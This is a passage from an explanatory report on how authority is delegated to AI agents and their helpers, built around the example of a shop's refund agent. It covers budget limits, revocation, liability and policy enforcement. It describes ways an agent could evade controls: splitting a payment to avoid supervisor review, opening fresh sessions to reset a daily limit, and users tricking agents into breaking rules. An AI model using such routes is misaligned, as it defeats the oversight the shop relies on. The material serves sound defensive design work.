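The budgets therefore need a rule for their sum:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

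B is what remains of the parent's budget, and each b is one helper's share. The refund agent could give its helpers $600 and $400, but it would then have nothing left for its own spending. The system has to reserve each share when the agent grants it, so that two simultaneous appointments can't use the same money.

Permission to look up orders needs no such rule, because one helper's searches don't use up another's. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) separates permissions that agents use up from permissions they can reuse. A parent can copy a reusable permission to two helpers without widening it, but if it copies a budget, both helpers may spend the same money. The refund agent can therefore give every helper its full $200 limit for a single refund, but the helpers have to share its $1,000 daily limit.

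In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for identifying agents and passing on their authority, each credential sets a spending limit but does not track how much has been spent. The software around it has to add up the spending, so a shop that relied on the credentials alone would allow the $1,200. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, reserves each helper's limit from the parent's remaining budget and also subtracts the helper's payments from that budget.

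*Agent Contracts* (2026) tested the sum rule on three agents that researched, analyzed and wrote up 50 topics, and their budgets never added up to more than the total. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it. This probably happened because of a problem Zhu and Wang point out: the system checks usage between actions, so a single action can exceed the budget before anyone knows how much it uses. Refunds are easier to limit because the amount is known in advance.

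Fixed shares can also leave money idle. If one helper has spent its $500 and the other has spent only $100, the first must turn away a customer who is owed $150, although $400 remains. A shared balance avoids this as long as both helpers can reach it. But if they lose their connection when $200 is left, each may pay out the full $200. Zhu and Wang prove that this risk is unavoidable if every disconnected agent may spend from a shared balance. A helper that must keep paying while offline therefore needs its own share in advance.

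Even the sum rule can fail when a message goes missing. Suppose the two helpers have paid out $850 when the first sends the bank a refund of $150, and the bank's reply gets lost. After a few minutes, the refund agent assumes that the payment has failed and gives the $150 to the second helper, which pays another customer. Then the first payment goes through, and the shop has paid out $1,150. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still can't distinguish a request that never reached the bank from a reply that is late.

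The remedy is to keep the $150 reserved, as in Wei and Xiong's model. Zhu and Wang's method releases it only with proof that the bank will never make the payment. If no proof comes either way, the system writes the money off. The total stays within the limit, but some customers may have to wait until the next day. Zhu and Wang prove that the limit holds under stated assumptions, including that every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules. They also tested the method by crashing programs mid-operation.

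### Allowed steps with a forbidden result

An agent can keep a $350 request from reaching the supervisor by splitting it into payments of $200 and $150. The split is harder to detect when two helpers make one payment each, because neither needs to know about the other's payment. The shop would notice only if it kept a single record of each customer request that covered every agent working on it.

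Information can leak in a similar way. Suppose one helper is allowed to read customers' bank details but not to send email, while another emails couriers but can't open customers' files. If the first includes the bank details in a note to the second, the second might forward them to a courier. The shop has allowed each step, but it never meant couriers to see bank details.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it on. One remedy they survey is information-flow control, in which restrictions stay attached to data as it moves between agents. Limiting what each helper may request isn't enough, because a helper can also learn information from its parent. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which deals with data that organizations share, lets the data's owner cap what any helper can obtain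 from the system, but acknowledges that the cap doesn't cover information learned from the parent.

*Bounded Agents* keeps a record of actions throughout the session and checks it before each new action. It also sets limits, such as on irreversible effects and the sensitivity of data, that can be lowered but not raised along the chain. Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the system decides on actions one at a time. If the system checked both parts of the $350 refund at once, neither would be in the record yet.

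A restriction can also get lost when one agent restates a task for another. Suppose the supervisor asks the refund agent to prepare a $350 refund for her approval, and the refund agent tells its helper that the refund is ready to pay. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for such failures, calls this *authorization drift*. No attacker is involved, and all the agents are trying to do what the user asked. In the benchmark, delegation may copy or narrow the user's authority but may not create it, widen it or activate it too early. Finishing the preparation doesn't count as approval, even if every agent agrees that the payment is due. If the bank checked for the supervisor's own approval, it would stop this payment however the agents described it.

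### Permission to grant permissions

The basic rule would let the refund agent pass on everything it has. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, calls for a stricter rule, *privilege attenuation*, under which an agent may pass on only the permissions that a subtask needs. The helper that judges photos should be able to view the photos for its own cases and do nothing else, so that an attacker who takes it over can't make payments.

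An agent may be good at a task but bad at judging who else could do it. The proposal therefore suggests *meta-permissions*, which specify the permissions that an agent may grant. The shop could allow the refund agent to look up orders and pay refunds, but let it pass on only the permission to look up orders. This takes a second set alongside the agent's permitted actions M(A):

G(A) ⊆ M(A)

G(A) contains the actions that agent A may permit a helper to take. If it is empty, A can't pass on any permissions.

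An agent that can't judge a possible helper may need an *external verifier*, a third party that examines the proposal and approves the transfer of permissions. *AESP* instead requires the human principal to sign a helper's certificate and rules before the helper can exist. The helper's later requests for review also go to that person, because a parent agent can't approve them. This keeps agents from approving each other's requests, but it takes up the supervisor's time whenever the refund agent wants help. An external verifier would save her time, but the shop would have to trust it.

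*Intelligent AI Delegation* offers these measures as a design, without experiments that compare them or a method for deciding which permissions belong in G(A).

### A chain of delegation as an access rule

*Overlaying Governance* turns delegation into a rule that a computer can check. It adds agents to an existing system of permissions for people. A delegation can pass on all or only some of the delegator's permissions, and it can depend on conditions such as the time. It can also require several people's approval or limit how many more times the authority can be passed on. An agent with a limit of 0 may not delegate at all, and an agent with a limit of 1 may appoint a helper that can't appoint another.

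For permission to view something, the rule for an agent is

View(a, o) ⇔ InScope(a, o) ∧ ∃u [HumanView(u, o) ∧ u →⁺ a]

- a is the agent and o is the object, such as a folder.
- InScope(a, o) means that the agent is currently working in the part of the organization that the object belongs to, or in a larger part that includes it.
- HumanView(u, o) means that a person u may view the object.
- u →⁺ a means that a chain of one or more delegations leads from that person to the agent, and that all their conditions hold now.

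Suppose the supervisor may view the folder of customers' photos. She delegates this permission to the refund agent until six o'clock, and the refund agent delegates it to the photo helper. The helper can open the folder while it has an active session in the returns department. At six it loses access because the supervisor's delegation has expired, although nobody has changed the refund agent's delegation to the helper.

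The paper proves that any agent with access can be traced back through a chain to a person who has the same access. This differs from the basic rule because the formula doesn't require the agents in between to have access. If the photo helper has a session in the returns department and the refund agent doesn't, the helper can open a folder that its parent can't. The helper's authority is then within the supervisor's but not within the refund agent's. A shop that wants each agent's authority to be narrower than its parent's has to add that requirement itself, and the paper leaves it to the designer to define "narrower" for particular work.

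The formula also has no term for a remaining balance, so it suits reusable permissions such as viewing and editing. Zhu and Wang count this scheme among those that keep permissions from growing but don't determine who may spend the last dollar of a budget.

*Overlaying Governance* measured how much the extra checks slow a system down, using artificial data modeled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest test had about 786,000 recorded relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, about 1.3 times as long as without agents, but the average check took 2.2 times as long, so a minority of checks were much slower. Even so, delays of this size would hardly matter for refunds.

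### Taking authority back

The credential in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* covers the first link of a chain, from an owner to an agent. It records both of them, a permission, a start time and an end time. Its rule for Alice and her trading agent, AgentX, has this form:

Authorized(u, a, p, t) ⇔ (u, a) ∈ Own ∧ ∃t₁, t₂ [(u, a, p, t₁, t₂) ∈ Del ∧ t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂] ∧ ¬Revoked(u, a, p, t)

An owner u has authorized agent a to use permission p at time t if u owns a, has delegated p to a for a period that includes t, and hasn't revoked the delegation. A program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) checks these conditions before it releases any money.

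Alice can revoke the permission early, but the ledger takes about 20 blocks, or four minutes, to make her revocation final. Trades above $10,000 must therefore wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. In the paper's example, AgentX submits a $50,000 trade and Alice revokes its permission five blocks later. The revocation is final at block 25, and the ledger rejects the trade at block 64. If she had waited until block 50, the revocation would not have been final until block 70, which might have been too late to stop the trade.

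Smaller trades don't have to wait, and the formula has no running total. A compromised agent could therefore make a series of $9,000 trades before a revocation took effect, unless another rule limited their total. The credential also has no entry for a helper. For AgentX to use one, Alice would have to issue a second credential, or another system would have to extend the chain.

In longer chains, withdrawing one agent's authority can also affect others. In *L3M*, where each agent has one parent, retiring an agent also retires all its helpers and their helpers. The outcome is harder to decide when an agent has two parents. If both the supervisor and the bookkeeper have delegated to the photo helper, the access rule in *Overlaying Governance* lets the helper keep its access after the supervisor withdraws her delegation, as long as the bookkeeper is also allowed to view the photos. That is reasonable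 if the supervisor only wanted to end her own delegation. But if she withdrew it because the helper was leaking photos, the shop has to revoke every chain of delegation that leads to the helper.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes automatically invalidating permissions along the whole chain if an agent's reputation score suddenly falls or monitoring detects suspicious behavior. This is fast, but false alarms could trigger it, as with Shajari's version numbers. The paper warns that dishonest clients may report false failures to damage an agent's reputation.

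A disconnected helper can't receive a revocation. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore records how long a delay is tolerable and recommends short-lived permissions for risky actions. If the shop's helpers have to renew their permissions every ten minutes, a disconnected helper can keep paying for at most ten minutes after the shop revokes its authority. Shorter periods reduce this risk but make the helper stop sooner when a connection fails for harmless reasons.

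The shop's control also depends on who runs the helpers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents run by one organization, agents run by several organizations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. The shop can shut down its own helpers. If an outside company runs the photo helper, the shop can stop sending it photos, but needs that company's cooperation to end work already in progress. Revoking the helper's authority cannot undo the disclosure of photos the company has already seen.

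### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the outside company's photo helper sends difficult pictures to an image service. The service is allowed to make mistakes in up to 2% of cases, and it wrongly reports that a customer's genuine photo is fake. The photo helper forwards the report to the refund agent, which rejects her $190 claim. Every agent has followed its rules, but the customer doesn't get the money the shop owes her.

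*Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that liability should follow the chain of contracts. Whoever accepts a task is accountable for all of it, including the parts they delegate. The customer therefore claims from the shop, the shop from the company that runs the photo helper, and that company from the image service. Each party must also check the work it receives and pass on signed reports, because the shop can't inspect a service it has no contract with.

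In a long chain, the person at the start can't reasonably check what the last agent does. The paper therefore proposes *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. An agent can't literally accept liability, since a program has no money of its own, and Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people bear responsibility. A firebreak therefore works only if a company, an insurer or a deposit backs the agent. Stopping to ask also carries a risk, because a supervisor who approves a chain she can't check may take the blame for results she never controlled. The paper calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

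*Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes a signed record that proves which person owns an agent, so the owner can't later deny owning it. The record can't make the owner pay more than the money deposited in advance, so an injured party has to go to court to recover the rest.

Neither answer fully covers the image service's mistake. The customer can still claim from the shop, which owes her the refund whatever its agents reported. But the service stayed within its permitted 2%, so the shop may have nobody to claim from. Similarly, if different companies run the two helpers with $600 each, neither has broken its contract, and the shop bears the extra $200 because its agent divided the budget badly. A principal can shift some of these losses by contract, for instance by making the image service pay for every mistake, but only if it anticipates them before the work begins.

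## What a delegation to an AI agent has to specify

The shop's original three-sentence instructions to its refund agent set two payment limits, left larger refunds to a supervisor and required a message to each customer. They didn't cover who may raise the limits, when the agent's authority ends or whether the agent may appoint helpers. Whoever builds the agent has to settle these questions, and the answers usually end up scattered through prompts, tool settings and program code, where the shop's owner is unlikely to read them.

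*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes that teams write two documents before they build anything. The *Agency Justification Record* explains why a task needs an agent, and the *Agentic Delegation Policy* states what the agent may do and who oversees it.

### Whether the task needs an agent

A good candidate for an agent meets most of six criteria:

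1. Nobody can fix the number or order of steps in advance.
2. The task depends on free text or ambiguous information that rigid rules handle badly.
3. The agent has to read or change outside systems, and not only produce text.
4. People can tell during the work whether it is going well.
5. The team can limit the harm, for example with approvals or reversible actions.
6. The team has named in advance a measurable advantage over simpler methods that would justify the extra complexity.

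A task is unsuitable for an agent, however many criteria it meets, if a fixed procedure already works well, nobody can verify the results, or the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. If the only reason for using several agents is that the design looks tidy, that also counts against using them.

The main example is a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. A coordinating agent divides the work among three helpers. One compares medication records, one deals with insurers and appointments, and one drafts instructions for the patient. The system meets all six criteria. For the sixth, it must reduce discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes.

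Fixing the target beforehand stops the team from choosing an easier one later, but 90 episodes may be too few to test it. If one discharge in ten previously had a medication error, the team would expect nine errors in 90 episodes. A 20% reduction would mean about seven, and a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

The discharge system presumably passes the exclusion of high-stakes actions, even though medication errors can kill, because the agents only prepare the discharge and a clinician has to sign it. The refund agent is harder to justify, because it makes payments that are hard to get back and an ordinary program could settle many of the simpler claims. The shop's best argument for an agent is that customers' messages and photos need interpreting, though it could use a language model for that step alone.

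Arora and colleagues reject their other example, an agent that would comment on programmers' code, and recommend a language model with a fixed prompt instead. The agent's steps are mostly predictable, its material is well structured, it needs only to read the code, and they expect little gain from it. It would have been quite safe, since a developer would check each comment before it appeared. Using the justification record, they therefore reject a safe agent that isn't needed and accept a riskier one with a clear use.

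### The hospital's delegation policy

Once a team has justified an agent, the delegation policy states its terms in six parts.

| Part | What it settles | Terms for the discharge system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What counts as success, and when to stop | Resolve or escalate every medication discrepancy and get a clinician's signature. Stop if chart data is still missing after two hours |
| Authority | What the agents may do alone, may only propose, and may never do | Alone: read charts and compare medication lists. Propose: discharge instructions. Never: sign discharge orders, send patients their instructions or change standing medication orders |
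| Information | What the agents may remember, and for how long | Delete the patient's notes when the episode closes, and keep only anonymous patterns |
| Coordination | When to ask, hand over or escalate | Take conflicts between helpers to a clinician |
| Assurance | Which logs and tests the team needs | Log every access to data, and test the system with malicious instructions hidden in discharge notes |
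| Evolution | What must happen when the model, tools or rules change | Repeat the tests of every authority boundary and escalation rule, and get clinical approval |

The stopping rule is easy to forget because it isn't a permission. Without one, an agent may repeat a permitted action indefinitely. Friday, for example, delayed a single meeting almost 50 times.

Even this carefully chosen example requires the coordinating agent to escalate a conflict after "N attempts" without giving N a value. A clinician might want to hear at once about a clash between two heart drugs but allow five attempts to reach a booking system. The program needs a number for each case, which a programmer will choose if the clinicians don't.

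Arora and colleagues developed the two documents with advice from two senior practitioners, one in business software and one in healthcare, but have not yet tested them on real projects. The documents are a sensible checklist, but nobody has shown that teams who use them build safer agents.

### Three verdicts on one action

A written policy also has to affect what the agent does. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe AgentBound, a program that checks each action before it takes effect. It consults three separate authorities:

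- The *delegated authorization* is the access that the agent has received, including its spending limits.
- The *behavioral constitution* is a signed set of the owner's rules, for example about when a person must approve an action.
- The *site action contract* is the target site's account of what the action does, including how risky it is, who will see the result and whether anyone can reverse it.

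Each authority returns one of three verdicts, along with any limits and obligations. *xChk* (2026), a proposal for verifying identities, gives AgentBound's order of verdicts as Deny < Review < Permit. The most restrictive verdict wins:

v = min(v_access, v_owner, v_site)

All the limits apply together, and the obligations add up.

In one example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its access permits the launch, but the owner's rules require a review. The result is "review", so a person has to approve the campaign first.

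A person's approval can satisfy a review but can't overturn a denial. If the shop limits the agent's access to $200, the verdict on the $350 refund is "deny", and the agent can't pay it even if the supervisor approves. For the supervisor's approval to count, the shop would have to allow larger payments in the access grant and make the $200 threshold a review in the owner's rules. It should then ask the bank to accept payments above $200 only with the supervisor's approval attached. Otherwise, one mistake in the owner's rules would let the agent make the larger payments without approval.

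For agents that run repeatedly, AgentBound separates a long-lasting grant from permission to act. The grant only allows the system to issue a short-lived permission for each run, tied to the current version of the owner's rules. If the owner changes a rule on Monday, the change applies to Tuesday's run without anyone reauthorizing the agent. AgentBound also signs a receipt for each decision, identifying the versions of the rules behind it, so an auditor can later repeat the decision and check that it followed from those rules.

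Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark but report no results yet. It would measure how often AgentBound reaches the correct verdict and how many violations it allows, first with access checks alone and then with the other authorities added. An extra authority can only make a verdict stricter or leave it unchanged, so the tests should also measure how many harmless actions are delayed. The results will depend heavily on the rules, because AgentBound can't correct a carelessly written constitution or a site's false description of its own actions.

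### The refund agent's record

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, writes a single rule for an agent as seven items:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

They are the actor (a), the action (x), the resource it affects (r), the condition (φ), the decision to allow, deny or escalate (δ), the evidence to keep (ε) and the person accountable for the rule (o). A whole delegation also needs terms that apply to all its rules, such as an expiry date. The refund agent's complete record might look like this:

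| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal and purpose | The shop. Pay customers the refunds they are owed, and no others |
| Decision-maker | The agent up to $200, and the supervisor above that. The supervisor also decides on doubtful photos, but if she hasn't answered after five minutes, that decision passes to the agent alone |
| Performer | The agent makes all payments. The supervisor enters account closures |
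| Permitted actions and limits | Look up orders, message customers and prepare account closures. Pay up to $200 for each customer request, or more with the supervisor's signed approval. Pay no more than $1,000 in any 24 hours, including approved refunds |
| Obligations | Message the customer after every refund |
| Conditions | The customer bought the item in the past 30 days, nobody has refunded it already, the returns policy is current, and no security alert is active |
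| Expiry | After 90 days, or as soon as someone replaces the AI model |
| Re-delegation | Helpers may look up orders and view the photos for their own cases. They may not make payments or appoint other helpers |
| Who may change it | The shop's owner. The supervisor may tighten or suspend it, and the agent may only suggest changes |
| Enforcement | A program outside the agent checks each payment just before it goes to the bank. The bank rejects payments above $200 that lack the supervisor's approval |

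Writing the record shows that the three sentences didn't specify whether an approved $350 refund counts toward the $1,000 daily limit, or whether a "day" starts at midnight. If the day does start at midnight, the agent could pay out $1,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $1,000 ten minutes later.

Every field prevents some failure, but a program can't check all of them.

| Field | What can happen without it | Who can check it |
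|---|---|---|
| Principal and purpose | The agent respects every limit and still pays people whom the shop owes nothing | A person |
| Decision-maker | The agent and the supervisor give a customer opposite answers | A program can check who decided, but whether a photo is doubtful needs judgment |
| Performer | The supervisor approves a refund, and each party expects the other to pay it | A program |
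| Permitted actions and limits | One mistake empties the account | A program |
| Obligations | A customer who hears nothing applies again, and the agent pays her twice | A program can check that a message went out, but not whether it was clear |
| Conditions | The agent refunds a kettle that is three years old | A program, if the facts are on file |
| Expiry | An agent that the shop stopped using in spring can still make payments in the fall | A program |
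| Re-delegation | The agent lets a badly secured helper make payments | A program |
| Who may change it | A customer persuades the agent to raise its own limit | A program can check who made a change, but not whether it was wise |
| Enforcement | The limits are only requests, which the agent may ignore | A program, by attempting a forbidden payment |

### What a program can check

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that checks agents' actions against such rules. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* uses the example of an agent that may process refunds when the amount is "less than $500". The service translates this English sentence into code, and a refund of exactly $500 fails the test. Our shop allows refunds "up to $200", so a rule that said "less than $200" would wrongly block a refund of exactly $200.

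AWS requires each rule to specify who may act, what they may do and when. It lists the condition "when the amount is reasonable" as a mistake, because a program can't evaluate it. A prohibition always overrides a permission, and anything that no rule permits is forbidden. That default is safer than the one for the KAoS robots, which could take any action that no rule mentioned.

Checking a limit on a single refund requires only the current request, but checking a daily limit requires a record of earlier ones. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the language Amazon released for rules that depend on such a record. These rules must specify whether they count requested or completed actions. Suppose an agent may transfer $5,000 in total and sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that counts only completed transfers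 allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that counts requested transfers blocks the third.

The shop should keep the daily total with the bank or in its own accounts rather than rely on the service's session history. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, that history covers a single session, and whoever calls the service chooses when a new session starts. If the refund agent opened a new session for each customer, it could pay six customers $200 each, or $1,200, without reaching its daily limit. Changing one of these history-based rules also ends all open sessions. An owner who tightened a rule at noon, after the agent had paid out $900, would unintentionally reset the count to zero.

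*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many rules a program can enforce, using 126 requirements for three agents that handled airline bookings, a car's voice controls and medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, following steps in order, and common sense. A language model wrote the medical rules, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what real companies need.

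In tests where enforceable rules appeared only in the agent's instructions, agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are now old models, broke at least one rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. The 78% figure came from tests in which users tried to trick the agent. Enforcing the rules in code prevented these violations and didn't reduce the share of tasks that the agents completed. One likely reason is that a blocked agent received an explanation and could try something else.

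Designers can sometimes replace a rule that requires judgment with one a program can check, but this may change what the rule permits. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a checkable version that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Under that version, the agent could not offer compensation in response to "I want my money back".

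The shop's purpose is even harder to reduce to a test. Suppose a customer buys a $190 dress every Friday, wears it to a party and returns it on Monday. Each refund satisfies every limit and condition in the record, but the shop may not want to keep giving them. Another AI model could look for such patterns, though it would make mistakes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) similarly argues that when a rule depends on whether a message contains personal data, only a fallible judge can decide whether it does.

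Koch suggests that a program should check a rule before the agent acts if the facts are available by then, the rule is precise and a mistake would be hard to undo. For a purchasing agent, "a person must approve purchases above €5,000" meets these conditions. Koch leaves "supplier rankings must be fair" to regular audits and human review because it does not meet them. The shop could similarly have its bookkeeper read a sample of refunds each month and look for customers like the one with the dresses.

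### When a full record costs too much

Suppose writing the refund agent's record takes two hours, at $40 an hour. If the record prevents an average loss of ten cents per refund, it recovers its $80 cost after 800 refunds, which a busy shop may reach within weeks. But if an employee asks an agent to order one $15 cable, writing such a record would cost more than five times as much as the cable.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a *complexity floor*, below which negotiating, specifying and checking a task can take more effort than the task is worth. The paper suggests skipping this formal process for short, predictable tasks with little at stake. Writing precise rules for every new task is also impractical, as Hong and colleagues note, and letting a model write them brings back the unreliability the rules were supposed to remove.

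Detailed delegations also take up people's attention. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked frameworks for agents' permissions third in importance among the priorities for AI security. According to its chapter on permissions, reviewers' attention will become the binding constraint as agents send more requests, and tired reviewers will approve requests without reading them. Requiring a record with ten fields for every small purchase would make this worse.

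The usual reply is that a person doesn't have to fill in every field, and payment systems already work this way. The example in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* describes an agent's spending authority in six fields: the reason, the maximum amount, the currency, the checkout session, the merchant and the expiry time. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* makes each authorization valid for one use. For the cable, software can fill in nearly all of these fields from the order, and the employee only has to confirm the item and price.

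AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also covers purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. The user signs constraints in advance, and the agent can approve any purchase that meets them. The protocol recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. The merchant and the payment companies check the purchase with ordinary code, not a language model. The current version doesn't cover re-delegation to another agent, so it doesn't need a field for that.

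Other defaults could come from the user's past choices. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people's decisions about sharing data were fairly consistent, and explored predicting new decisions from old ones. This would save time but also copy bad habits. Claude Code's users approved nearly all of the agent's permission requests, and a system that learned from them might do the same. An agent could also draft rules, since it often has the details of the task. *ActPlane* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on agents, allows this as long as the agent's rules can't weaken those set by a higher authority.

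Restrictive defaults seem a good solution for small tasks. An empty re-delegation field should mean the agent may not appoint helpers, and an empty expiry field should mean the authority ends with the task. The person still has to supply the purpose and the limits, because no default can determine which cable to buy or how much it is worth. If software fills in the rest, writing the record might take six minutes instead of two hours. At the same wage and saving per task, the record would then pay for itself after 40 tasks instead of 800.

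But if employees ask agents for 1,000 separate cables, the company can spend $15,000 even though each order stays within its own $15 limit. The default record therefore also needs a limit on total spending across all tasks, and somebody at the company has to choose it.
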